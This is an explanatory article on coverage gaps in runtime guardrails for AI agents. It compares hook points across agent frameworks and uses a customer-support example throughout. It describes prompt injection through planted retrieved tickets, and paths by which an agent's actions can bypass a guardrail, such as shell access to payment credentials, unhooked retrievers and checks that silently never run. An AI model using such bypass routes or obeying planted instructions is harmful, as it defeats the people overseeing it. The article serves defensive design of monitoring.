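# Coverage gaps in runtime guardrails for AI agents

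## What is a runtime guardrail, and what does it mean for it to cover a step?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching files, running commands, querying a database or paying out money. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, the agent harness, builds the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. The output sometimes specifies the wrong action, because the model made a mistake or because a third party planted instructions in a document that the model reads, so developers add checks outside the model. A runtime guardrail is a check of this kind that runs while the agent is working and can allow, change or block a single step. It may be as simple as a rule against refunds above $100, or as elaborate as a second language model that screens every message.

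Only some of an agent's steps pass through the point where a developer attaches a guardrail. These steps make up the guardrail's coverage, because a guardrail can evaluate only the steps that pass through its position. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring the difference between covered and uncovered steps, starts from this observation.

### One turn of an agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle in the company's own harness. The harness sends the model a prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is only a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Each such round is a turn, and the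 loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixing failing software tests first runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports success. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same loop but adds the hand-off, in which the model passes the work to another agent and the harness restarts the loop with that agent in charge.

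The natural place for a check is between the model's request for an action and the action itself, because the model's text has no effect outside the loop until the harness acts on it. The start of the loop is less convenient, because by the time the harness calls the model, the prompt is complete and whatever code picked its documents has already run.

A hook is a point in the harness where outside code runs before or after a given kind of step. A hook could sit before or after a model call or a tool call, or at a hand-off, but frameworks differ in which of these they offer. The weakest hooks, called observe-only, just report a step so that the outside code can log it or raise an alarm. Stronger hooks let the code change the step, for instance by rewriting a tool's arguments before the tool runs or deleting an address from its result before the model reads it. The strongest let the code block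 the step. In OpenAI's tool guardrails, for example, the check can let the call proceed, skip it or replace its output with a message, or raise an error.

The effect of a block depends on when it happens. A check that runs after the tool can keep the output from the model, but by then the tool has already acted, for example by sending money. After a block, according to Anthropic, its model Claude receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the different approach uses a path without a hook, the guardrail has redirected the action without stopping it.

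The wording of the refusal matters too. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail whose policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, on a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks with no guardrail, 70.9% with one that gave feedback when it refused, and 68.9% with one that refused without feedback. Only the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% is larger than chance would readily explain.

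In a milder form of blocking, the harness waits for a person to approve or reject the tool call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the harness records an interruption instead of running the tool, then resumes the run from its saved state after the person decides.

### A support agent, step by step

An online shop's customer-support agent, for example, looks up past tickets in a vector index, a database that stores each text with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and makes similar texts easy to find. The agent searches the web with a hosted tool, which runs on the model provider's servers and not in the shop's harness. It issues refunds with a function tool, which the shop's developers wrote and the harness runs. It sends disputes to a separate billing agent. This mixture is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* sorts tools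 into those that fetch data, those that take actions and those that are themselves agents, and the shop uses all three kinds.

A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a pair of headphones, and that she also disputes the delivery fee.

1. The night before, an indexing job computes an embedding for every closed ticket and writes it to the vector index.
2. The customer's message reaches the harness.
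3. The retriever, the component that selects documents for the model's context, computes an embedding of the message.
4. The retriever searches the index and returns the three most similar past tickets.
5. The harness assembles the context (system prompt, tool definitions, conversation, tickets) and calls the model.
6. The model requests a web search for reports of a double-charging fault at the payment company. The provider's servers run the search and feed the results to the model.
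7. The model proposes a refund, giving the order number and the amount.
8. The harness runs the refund tool, and the money moves.
9. The harness adds the tool's result to the context and calls the model again.
10. The model hands the conversation to the billing agent because of the disputed fee.
11. The billing agent works on the dispute with its own instructions, model calls and tools.
12. The billing agent's reply goes to the customer.

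*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agent runs, counts retrieval calls, memory accesses and delegation among the units of a run, alongside tool invocations. A developer who thinks of agent safety as a matter of tool calls will put a check on the support agent's refund tool. This is a sensible place to begin, since the refund is the only step here that directly costs the shop money. The check covers steps 7 and 8, and step 9 if it also inspects the result. It does not cover step 4, which may bring in another customer's home address or a ticket containing hidden instructions, or step 12, which may promise the customer something the shop cannot deliver.

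### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Engineers faced this problem when many users began to share one computer. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles. One was complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that the rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also wrote that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed since. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply this last point to agents, arguing that each attempt should be checked, not only the first. A harness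 that treated the approval at step 8 as permission for every later refund in the conversation would break the rule.

Saltzer and Schroeder also compared protection to building an impenetrable wall around an object, with a guard posted at its only door. Discussions of agent guardrails tend to focus on the guard and neglect the wall. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, which requires isolating the agent no matter how good the check is. Suppose the support agent could also run shell commands on a machine that stores the shop's payment credentials. It could then use those credentials to issue refunds without going through the refund tool's check. *Kairos* (2026) similarly objects that a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tools can detect only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits on the host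 machine, where all input and output must pass, behind an isolation layer that leaves no other channel.

The reference monitor is three years older than complete mediation. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. A reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker would alter it. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody could know that it meets the first two requirements.

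Anderson attached a condition to the second demand. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The study applied this rule to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program relied on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

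The same reasoning applies to step 4. If no check examines what the retriever returns, the shop's security depends on the retriever and the ticket archive behind it, whether or not anyone decided that it should. The archive is a poor thing to depend on because any customer can write to it and nobody can verify all of its contents.

Guardrails that are themselves language models have difficulty meeting Anderson's third demand, smallness. OpenAI's documentation illustrates its input guardrails with a second model that judges whether a customer is asking for help with mathematics homework, and no one can test that model on every possible message. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) fits the demand well because its check uses no model to decide and computes its verdict from a single string of text. The check runs on every tool call, which would meet the demand that the system always invoke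 it at step 7, but not at step 4, where the harness makes no tool call.

Still, an unchecked step is not always a gap. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should review until satisfied that it is accounted for or unimportant. That standard seems right for agents too. The shop can leave step 3 unchecked if someone can explain why a bad embedding would do no harm.

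### Being present and intervening

A guardrail can be present at a step without acting on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes mediation, in which the system observes the step and evaluates its policy, from enforcement, in which the system blocks, alters or reverses the step. Tallam places seven mediation points along the agent's loop: forming a plan, retrieving context, choosing a tool, generating its arguments, committing the action, returning the output, and sealing the audit record. In the support example, retrieving context is step 4, choosing the tool and generating its arguments belong to step 7, committing the action is step 8, and returning the output is step 9. The system can block an action locally until it is committed. After that, it must compensate for something that has already happened, and some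 effects, such as a sent email, cannot be reversed.

Tallam argues that a guardrail should be present even at steps where it is not meant to intervene, because many rules depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a shop may decide that an agent that has read one customer's records must not retrieve another's in the same session. To apply that rule at the second retrieval, the guardrail needs a record of the first, even though it had no reason to intervene then. Even an observe-only hook therefore has some value, provided its report arrives before the later step that depends on it. But such a hook does not provide mediation in Tallam's full sense, which requires that the system be able to intervene at every point, whether by pausing the agent, referring the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the step, deferring it or rolling it back.

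Tallam's architecture is a specification. The case for presence at all seven points is a structural argument, not a formal proof, and Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine but not the whole system with a live agent. Tallam also concedes that current software offers the least explicit hook at plan formation, in theory the most valuable place to intervene. Most existing systems check at commitment.

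### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is separate from how well the guardrail judges actions, and Toyoda and colleagues define their terms to reflect this. An action is checked if it reaches the guardrail, bypassed if it takes effect without reaching it, and prevented if something other than the policy blocks it. If the refund call at step 8 passes through the shop's guardrail, it counts as checked, even if the guardrail approves a fraudulent claim. If a different tool contains code that contacts the payment company directly, a refund made that way counts as bypassed. If a network filter happens to block that connection, the refund counts as prevented, although no policy was applied to it.

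A guardrail stops *c* × *a* of all harmful steps, where *c* is the share of harmful steps that pass through the enforcement point (the place where the guardrail's decision takes effect) and *a* is the share of those that it correctly stops. For example, if half of an agent's harmful steps reach the guardrail and it stops 99% of those, it stops 49.5% of all harmful steps. A perfect classifier would raise that to 50%, while extending the existing classifier to the other half would raise it to 99%. An adversary can make the result worse by choosing paths that avoid the enforcement point, which pushes *c* towards zero.

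A later check can still catch harm that starts at an uncovered step. If a planted ticket at step 4 leads the model to propose an unjustified refund, the proposal must still pass the check at step 7. Tallam relies on this, aiming to stop the effects of planted instructions instead of detecting the instructions. The defence works when the resulting action is identifiable as wrong under the policy. It works less well when the refund looks ordinary, with a real order number and a plausible amount, and it doesn't help when the harm is that the reply at step 12 includes another customer's address.

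Even a guardrail that covers every step can lack the information needed to decide correctly whether to allow it. In the benchmark runs of *LEANGUARD*, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that its policy forbids and that changed the state of the simulated system. With the guardrail in place, none of the 1,702 calls it stopped went through. But some of the calls it stops are to tools, such as shell commands, whose effect it cannot determine. It stops these as a precaution, which presumably prevents some legitimate work. According to *Kairos*, whether an action is authorised often depends on where its data came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only approximate the data's origin, and the user's intent cannot be spelled out in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block actions will either stop legitimate work or let attacks through.

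## Which steps can a developer hook in current agent frameworks?

Whether the shop's developer can check each of the support agent's twelve steps depends mostly on the framework, the ready-made code used to build a harness. Six products give a fair idea of the range. The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a finished harness that users can extend. LangChain and LlamaIndex are open-source libraries for building applications around language models. Dapr Agents is a framework whose agents can resume after a crash, and Microsoft Foundry is a cloud service for building and running agents. The six products' hooks differ in where they sit and what they can do there.

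### Tool calls

Function tools have the best hooks. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks that a developer can attach to a single function tool to run before and after every call. These checks do not cover hosted tools or three built-in SDK tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and apply patches to files.

The limit on the hosted web search at step 6 probably exists because the tool runs outside the shop's harness, which therefore can't call the developer's code between the request and the result. The limit is harder to justify for the built-in tools, which OpenAI describes as local. The shell tool has a weaker hook than the refund tool even though it is more dangerous, since a shell command can do almost anything the machine's permissions allow and the refund tool can only issue refunds. To check shell commands this way, a developer can write a function tool that runs them and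 attach the guardrail to it.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, developers attach hooks to events instead of tools. One event fires before a tool call and another after it, and a hook on either event runs for every tool unless the developer narrows it. Before the call, the hook can deny it, refer it to the user or rewrite its arguments. After the call, the hook can replace the result. Hooks also cover tools from MCP servers (the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting harnesses to servers that offer tools and data). They also run when a sub-agent, an agent started by another agent to do part of a task, calls a tool.

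When someone adds a tool, an event hook with no filter covers it immediately, while a scheme that attaches guardrails to individual tools leaves it uncovered until someone writes a guardrail for it. If the shop's developers later add a tool that issues gift vouchers, a spending limit on the refund tool will not apply to it.

Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* describes a hook that runs before each tool call and receives the tool's name, its arguments and its origin, such as the agent's own code or an MCP server. The hook can rewrite the arguments, return a stored result without running the tool, deny the call, or pause the agent until a person approves. Unusually, the hook must return the same decision each time a call is replayed and must not contact outside services, because Dapr rebuilds the agent's state after a crash by replaying its workflow. The hook can therefore enforce a rule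 against refunds above $100, but it can't call a second language model to judge each refund.

In Foundry, developers choose checks from a list instead of writing their own. Microsoft provides classifiers for risks such as violent content, personal data and planted instructions, and a developer can apply them at up to four intervention points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. No check on the list obviously covers the shop's $100 limit. The two tool points are still in preview, and the checks apply only to agents built in Foundry's own agent service, although companies can register other agents on the platform.

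The tool must also support the check. In April 2026 Microsoft listed only eight tools that did, among them its Azure search service, two tools that search the web through Bing, a browser automation tool, and connectors for Azure Functions and for web services described in the OpenAPI format. For any other tool, including one from an MCP server, the controls at the two tool points have no effect. With a supported tool, if a classifier flags a proposed call, the tool does not run and the agent stops until the user writes again.

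### Model calls, retrieval and events that only report

LangChain has two mechanisms, and the older one, callbacks, covers many kinds of step but by default can only observe them. LangChain's *Callbacks* lists events for the start, end and failure of model calls, tool calls, retrievals and chains (sequences of steps that LangChain runs as a unit), as well as for an agent's actions and its finish. At step 4, the callback for the end of a retrieval receives the retrieved documents. But LangChain documents no return value that would let a callback change a document or refuse a call. If a callback raises an error, the run continues by default. A developer can change that default so that the error stops the run, which gives callbacks a crude form of control.

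The newer mechanism is middleware, code that the developer places in the agent's execution path, where it can intervene. Microsoft's *Use Foundry Content Safety middleware with LangChain* shows how to add content moderation and a check for planted instructions to LangChain agents this way. The package it uses, which LangChain marks as experimental, can also compare a generated answer with the documents the agent retrieved. Middleware is the better place to start for a guardrail that must stop something. Callbacks remain useful for recording steps where nothing needs to be stopped.

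LlamaIndex's *Callbacks* also describes events for logging and tracing. It is the only one of the six guides with an embedding event, which reports only the number of texts embedded. Other events report the documents retrieved for a query and the prompt and response of each model call. None of the nine event types covers tool calls. LlamaIndex's callbacks therefore report steps 3 and 4 of the support agent but not the refund, which is the only one of these three steps that OpenAI's tool guardrails cover.

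Such events can still serve the purpose Tallam intends. A LangChain callback at step 4 could record whose tickets the retriever returned, and a check on the refund tool could block refunds to anyone else.

Hooks on the model call deserve more attention than they usually get, because everything the model reads arrives there. Dapr offers one hook before each call and one after. The first can rewrite the prompt, supply a canned reply or refuse the call, while the second can only rewrite the model's message. Unlike the tool hook, both may contact outside services, so they can use a second language model to do the checking. But a hook can also bring in unchecked material. In Dapr's main example, the hook before the model call runs a web search and inserts the results into the prompt, with a warning that the text is untrusted. The search involves no tool call, so a check on tool calls would miss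 it.

Claude Code has no hook event just before the model call. Its hook on the user's prompt can block the prompt or add material to it but cannot rewrite it, so a developer who wants to keep card numbers from the model has to reject the whole message. Another hook reports when Claude Code loads a project's instruction files into the context, but it cannot stop the loading.

### Checks that never run

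Some of these frameworks accept a check without raising an error but never run it. A developer who relies on the configuration file will overestimate the guardrail's coverage.

In Claude Code, filters can keep a hook from running. Suppose a hook is meant to block destructive shell commands. When the model requests a command, Claude Code fires an event before the tool call. It checks the tool's name against the hook's matcher, here the name of the shell tool, and then checks the command against an optional condition, such as a pattern for deletion commands. If both match, the hook runs and can deny the call. If either doesn't, Claude Code skips the hook, and the call proceeds as if the hook didn't exist.

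A small error in a hook's matcher can remove its coverage. Claude Code treats a matcher made only of ordinary characters as an exact name, so `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools from an MCP server called "memory". To cover them all, the developer needs `mcp__memory__.*`. If a plugin bundles the server, the tool names also include the plugin's name, so a matcher written for the server alone never fires. Anthropic describes the optional condition on commands as best-effort and recommends Claude Code's separate permission system for hard rules.

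One type of call, EndConversation, triggers neither tool event, whatever the matcher, so a log built from the tool hooks will not contain these calls. The name suggests that this exception is harmless. It is also documented, so a designer can account for it, as Saltzer and Schroeder asked.

Skills, which are packages of instructions that can include their own hooks, can also leave a gap in coverage. The skills from one source can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session. A skill that would exceed the limit still runs, but without any of its own hooks, and a developer has to search the debug log to find out.

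Dapr lets a developer register a hook to run after each tool call, but as of late November 2026, it never calls that hook. A developer can instead use the hook before the next model call to inspect the tool's result before the model reads it.

The order of hooks matters in Dapr too. When several hooks are set to run before a tool call, Dapr runs them in the order they were registered and stops at the first one that does anything other than let the call proceed, including rewriting an argument. If the shop's first hook corrects the format of order numbers and the second enforces the refund limit, Dapr skips the limit check whenever the first hook makes a correction, so the blocking check should be registered first.

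Similarly, a developer in Foundry can add two of the preview checks to a guardrail and assign it to an agent, but Microsoft notes that neither takes effect for agents. One of them tests whether an answer is grounded in its sources. An agent's guardrail also fully replaces its underlying model's guardrail, so a check that a developer set on the model doesn't apply to the agent unless the agent's guardrail includes it too.

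Other people can remove a check as well. In Claude Code, a project's settings can switch off all the hooks that its users have defined, but not those that an administrator has placed in centrally managed settings. Managed hooks therefore come closer to the tamper-proof mechanism that Anderson demanded. Developers can easily catch the silent failures by attempting an action that the check should block, once for each tool and again after every upgrade.

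### The inventory

The table shows how each step can be hooked, based on the six frameworks' guides to their hooks. "Block" means that a check can stop the step, and "observe only" means that a check can report the step but not stop it. "None" means that the documented hooks or supported tools don't cover the step. "Not documented" means that the guide doesn't specify which of these applies, so a developer would have to consult other documentation or test the framework.

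| Step | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Code | LangChain callbacks | LlamaIndex callbacks | Dapr Agents | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | block (first agent only) | block | observe only | observe only | block (at the model call) | block |
| Model call | not documented | none | observe only | observe only | block | none |
| Function tool | block | block | observe only | none | block | block (supported tools) |
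| Hosted tool | none | not documented | not documented | none | not documented | block (supported tools) |
| MCP tool | not documented | block | not documented | none | block | none |
| Retrieval | not documented | block (if a tool does it) | observe only | observe only | none | block (supported search tools) |
| Embedding | not documented | none | none | observe only | none | none |
| Sub-agent start | not documented | observe only | not documented | none | not documented | not documented |
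| Hand-off | not documented | not documented | not documented | none | not documented | not documented |
| Final output | block (last agent only) | observe only (can demand more work) | observe only | observe only | none (can rewrite) | block |

Four of the six frameworks can block a function tool. None has a documented way to block an embedding, the start of a sub-agent or a hand-off as a separate step. The frameworks that can block retrieval do so only when it is a tool call, which does not cover the shop's retriever if it runs before the model call, as at step 4.

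The hooks in the row for final output differ more than they appear to. Claude Code's hook at the end of a turn can send the agent back to work, but by then the text has normally been streaming to the user's screen. OpenAI's output guardrail can stop a reply, but only if the guardrail belongs to the last agent in the workflow, which is the billing agent in the shop example.

### AgentSpec: a rule language built on hooks

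Hooks tell a developer where a check can run but not how to write one. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language for the purpose. Their opening example is an agent with access to a bank account, whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the transfer is fine, but an agent might one day pick a different Bob. The rule has three parts:

1. The trigger names the event that activates the rule, here a transfer that the agent is about to make.
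2. The predicates are conditions that the program tests when the event occurs. This rule has one: the recipient is not a family member.
3. The enforcement is the response if every predicate is true. Here the agent must ask the user to confirm.

Formally, an AgentSpec rule is a triple *r* = (*η*, *P*, *E*), where *η* is the triggering event, *P* is a set of predicates and *E* is a sequence of enforcement functions. Let *u* be the user's request and *τ* the agent's trajectory, which consists of the states it has passed through and the actions between them. The agent violates the rule if *η* occurs and *p*(*u*, *τ*) is true for every *p* in *P*, so the predicates describe the dangerous case, not the permitted one. When a rule is violated, AgentSpec applies the enforcement functions in order, and each one alters the trajectory.

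AgentSpec can enforce a rule in four ways. It can end the task, ask the user whether to proceed, carry out an action the developer specified in advance, or tell the model that it has violated the rule and let it plan a correction. For the shop, a rule could trigger on the refund tool, check whether the amount exceeds $100, and if so, ask a staff member to decide.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain by intercepting the internal function that runs each round of the agent's loop. AgentSpec has three decision points: before an action, after an action produces a result, and when the agent finishes. In the support example, these fall between steps 7 and 8, at step 9, and just before step 12. A retriever that runs before the loop, as at step 4, triggers none of them.

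The first tests gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent often refused or did something else, but it planned to run code 422 times, and AgentSpec's handwritten rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate above 90%, which matches the results if two categories are excluded (333 of 364, or 91%). In those two categories, the instructions asked for code with a particular bug, but the agent wrote code without it, so there was nothing for the rules to flag. Of the other 31 unflagged programs, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where code leaks information indirectly, for instance through its timing. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

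Without AgentSpec, a household robot agent completed between 15% and 79% of the dangerous tasks in nine of ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any category, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. AgentSpec also made an autonomous vehicle comply in all eight driving scenarios where it had previously broken traffic rules or got stuck. Testing the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a run of the coding agent took 25 seconds on average.

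Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well. Given a tenth of the risky code examples, o1 produced rules that flagged 87% of the rest. Some of these rules matched only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. In driving, where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

These results measure accuracy. All 422 programs had to go through the Python interpreter, and AgentSpec's check ran immediately before it, so coverage was complete by design. The experiments don't show how well the rules would work in an agent with hosted tools or a separate retriever.

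The system also has to be adapted to each framework. Wang and colleagues call it framework-agnostic, which is true of the language. But for AutoGen, Microsoft's multi-agent framework, they identify a different function for developers to intercept, and for the driving software they translate the rules into instructions for its motion planner. Developers have to find the right place to add the rules in each framework and check that it is still right after an update.

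### Checking only the reply

A guardrail that must work across many frameworks can run at the one stage that most of them share. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by placing its guard model at the pre-reply stage, just before the agent's final answer reaches the user. The guard is a small language model trained to judge whether an agent's whole run was safe.

They give two reasons. Long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and a check after each would slow the agent down. They also surveyed popular frameworks and found that the available hooks varied widely, but the widely used frameworks had the pre-reply stage.

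The reported speeds make the first reason persuasive for this guard. Each of its judgments ran to about 300 to 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), which takes roughly 5 to 10 seconds. That delay is tolerable once per reply, but a check after each of a hundred tool calls would add 8 to 17 minutes. Other checks are faster. Microsoft puts the delay at 50 to 100 milliseconds for each intervention point in Foundry, so checking before and after each of a hundred tool calls would add 10 to 20 seconds. AgentSpec's rules would add less than a second.

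The inventory above only partly supports the second reason. All six frameworks have some hook at or near the final output, but only two can block that output outright. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by placing a proxy between the agent and the user interface. The proxy collects the agent's tool calls, their results and the draft reply, holds the draft until the guard model has judged the run, then delivers or withholds it.

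They tested two sizes of the guard on an agent that ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. The figures count the unsafe replies that still reached the user:

| Test set | No guardrail | Smaller guard (0.8 billion parameters) | Larger guard (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety, harmful financial actions | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 76 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
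| CIK-Bench, attacks on personal agents | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, which were not designed for whole runs, stopped nothing on AgentHazard. On CIK-Bench, Llama Guard had 14 unsafe replies, slightly fewer than the larger AgentDoG model. The ClawSafety set is so small that the two AgentDoG models differ by a single case.

How Liu and colleagues chose the cases matters more for coverage. They kept only those in which a check on the final reply could still prevent or at least assess the harm. They kept 35 cases from CIK-Bench, because many of its attacks do their damage earlier, through the agent's actions. The results therefore apply only to harm that arises at the final reply, where the guardrail runs. In the shop, a pre-reply check could stop the agent from sending a customer someone else's address at step 12, but it would come too late to stop a fraudulent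 refund at step 8. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend adding checks on selected tool calls, permission limits and human approval for high-risk actions.

### A common specification

Standardising the hooks is the alternative to settling for the shared stage. Microsoft published its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, complaining that an organisation using several frameworks has to rewrite the same policy for each. The specification defines eight points at which a harness should consult a policy: when the agent starts, on input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on output and when the agent shuts down. The policy can allow the step, warn, deny it or escalate it to a person. A developer writes the policy once, and the harness supplies the context the policy needs in a fixed format. In Microsoft's example, a rule that stops an agent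 from emailing people outside the company gives the same verdict in a Python program and a JavaScript one.

Much of the work of attaching checks to agent frameworks remains to be done. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract*, part of the same toolkit, describes separate adapters for ten frameworks and recommends a way to hook into each. It uses the hooks that a framework already exposes, so it cannot add a check where no hook exists.

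The Python package *agent-control-specification* handles one such limit sensibly. Its wrapper for MCP servers covers tool calls but not other things a server can offer, such as stored documents and prompt templates. If an agent tries to use a method known to be unsupported, the wrapper blocks the attempt. In Toyoda and colleagues' terms, the step is prevented rather than bypassed. The agent loses a capability until someone writes the missing adapter, but developers can see the gap.

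None of the eight hook points is specific to retrieval, embedding, the start of a sub-agent or a hand-off. The point before each model call comes closest to covering retrieval, because retrieved documents have to pass through it to reach the model. By then, though, they are part of a finished prompt, so a check has to work out which passages came from a customer's old ticket and which came from the shop.

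## What happens when documents reach the model without a tool call?

A retrieved document can change a model's answer. Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a store of documents and adding the results to the model's prompt. NVIDIA's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a guide to its guardrail library, gives the example of an employee who asks her company's chatbot how many vacation days she gets. The model guesses up to two weeks. When the developer adds a passage from the employee handbook, the model correctly answers 20 days, but a wrong passage would have changed the answer just as easily.

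A passage can also change how the model behaves, because the model may treat its text as instructions. LangChain's retrieval tutorial gives an example from its sample document, a blog post about agents. Part of the post describes a program that must respond in JSON. If a search returns that part, the model may answer the user in JSON too, even though nobody wrote the text as an attack. The tutorial's prompts tell the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but LangChain concedes that no such measure is foolproof, since instructions and data share the same context.

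Whether a guardrail can examine a passage before the model reads it depends largely on what starts the search.

### One retriever, two designs

In a fixed pipeline, the harness searches on every question. LangChain's version gives the model no tools. Before the model call, code takes the user's last message, finds the two most similar passages in the vector index and pastes them into the system prompt. The harness then calls the model once. Hooks on tool calls never run because there is no tool call. This also puts the passages among the developer's instructions, separated only by a one-sentence warning.

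In the other design, the developer wraps the same search in a function tool, and the model decides when to use it. LangChain tested this version by asking for the standard method for breaking down a task and the common extensions of that method. The model searched for the method, read the results, searched again for extensions and answered. Each search was an ordinary tool call, so a developer could have checked both queries and both sets of results.

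Wrapping a retriever this way is an example of indirect modelling, which means presenting a step that has no hook as another kind of step that has one. The wrapper changes only how the harness accesses the index and search function.

### The support agent both ways

The shop's support agent uses a fixed pipeline. The harness searches past tickets using the customer's whole message and pastes three of them into the prompt. Suppose one ticket includes another customer's home address, and another includes planted instructions for support agents to approve refunds without looking up the order. The model reads both before any tool hook has run.

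If the shop turns the retriever into a tool, the model might search for "customer charged twice for one order". A hook before the call can inspect that query and remove anything private the model copied into it from the conversation. A hook after the call can delete the address and remove the planted ticket before the model reads the results. The table compares what each hook receives in the two designs.

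| Hook | Fixed pipeline | Retriever as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| User input | the customer's message | the customer's message |
| Before the search tool | never runs | the model's search query |
| After the search tool | never runs | the text of the three tickets |
| Before the model call | a prompt that already contains the tickets | at first a prompt without tickets, then one with the tickets as a tool result |
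| Before the refund tool | the order number and amount | the order number and amount |
| Final output | the draft reply | the draft reply |

Some of these entries depend on how the code is written. OpenAI's input guardrails, for instance, receive the same input as the agent. If the shop's code runs the search before it starts the agent and includes the tickets in that input, the check on user input will also receive the tickets, mixed with the customer's words. In LangChain's pipeline, the search runs in the code before the model call, so a check at that point has to come after the search, or the prompt it examines won't contain the tickets.

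LangChain's callbacks have separate events for retrievers and tools. The retriever events may not fire in either version in the tutorial, because both call the vector index's search function directly instead of going through a retriever object. Callbacks attached to one object also don't carry over to the objects it calls, while callbacks supplied with a request do. A developer who plans to rely on these events to log retrieval should run a search and check that it appears in the log.

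### What the wrapper hides

A hook on a wrapped retriever receives a query and then some passages. It learns nothing about how the search chose them.

A hook that checks a tool's arguments can miss a mistake in access filtering. Mastra, a framework for building agents, has a tool for searching document stores in Bedrock, Amazon's cloud AI service. The model supplies only the text of the query. The user's identity, which determines which documents the search may return, comes from the request or from a default that the developer sets. This is good design because the model can't obtain someone else's documents by changing an argument, but it also leaves the user's identity out of the arguments that the hook checks. If the default is a staff account and the application doesn't supply the customer's identity, the search runs with staff permissions and the tool call looks exactly like a correct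 one.

The results can lack context too. In one of its two search modes, Mastra's tool may omit each passage's source and relevance score. A hook could then detect an address in a ticket but not determine whether it belongs to the customer asking. LangChain's wrapper handles this better because it returns text for the model along with the original documents and their metadata for the application. A check should use the original documents where the framework provides them.

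The hook also can't check passages that the search leaves out. According to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*, a search returns up to five passages by default, and developers can restrict it further, for example to recently modified documents. If a misleading ticket pushes the shop's refund policy down to sixth place, the hook never receives the policy and may find nothing wrong with the five passages it does receive.

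The hook also doesn't check documents in the index that a search hasn't returned. A planted ticket can sit in the archive for months before a question matches it, and the hook will not find it until then. Finding it earlier requires checking documents as they enter the index.

Some retrieval tools also write answers from what they find. AWS offers a gateway that presents its document stores to agents as two tools. One runs a single search and returns the most relevant passages. The other plans and runs several searches and, by default, also returns an answer written by a model. If the shop used the second tool, that model would read the planted ticket before the shop's hook received anything, and its answer might repeat the false instruction in different words.

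Passages can also reach a model outside the search tool's result. In a newer LangChain design, the search tool saves each passage to a file, and sub-agents read the files and report back to the main agent. The developer then also needs a check on file reading, because that is where the text enters a model's context.

Finally, a wrapper covers only the code that uses it. Suppose the shop wraps its retriever, but an older function still looks up similar tickets without the wrapper whenever a conversation starts. Toyoda and colleagues would call those searches bypassed. The shop can close this gap by giving only the wrapper the index's password. The old function will then fail, and someone will notice and fix it.

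### What the change costs

LangChain describes the tool design as a good general-purpose choice and the fixed pipeline as fast and effective for simple questions. With a tool, the model can skip the search when a customer only says hello, write a query based on the whole conversation, and search again if the first results are poor. But each search needs at least two model calls, one to write the query and one to answer. The developer also loses some control, because the model may search when it doesn't need to or fail to search when it should.

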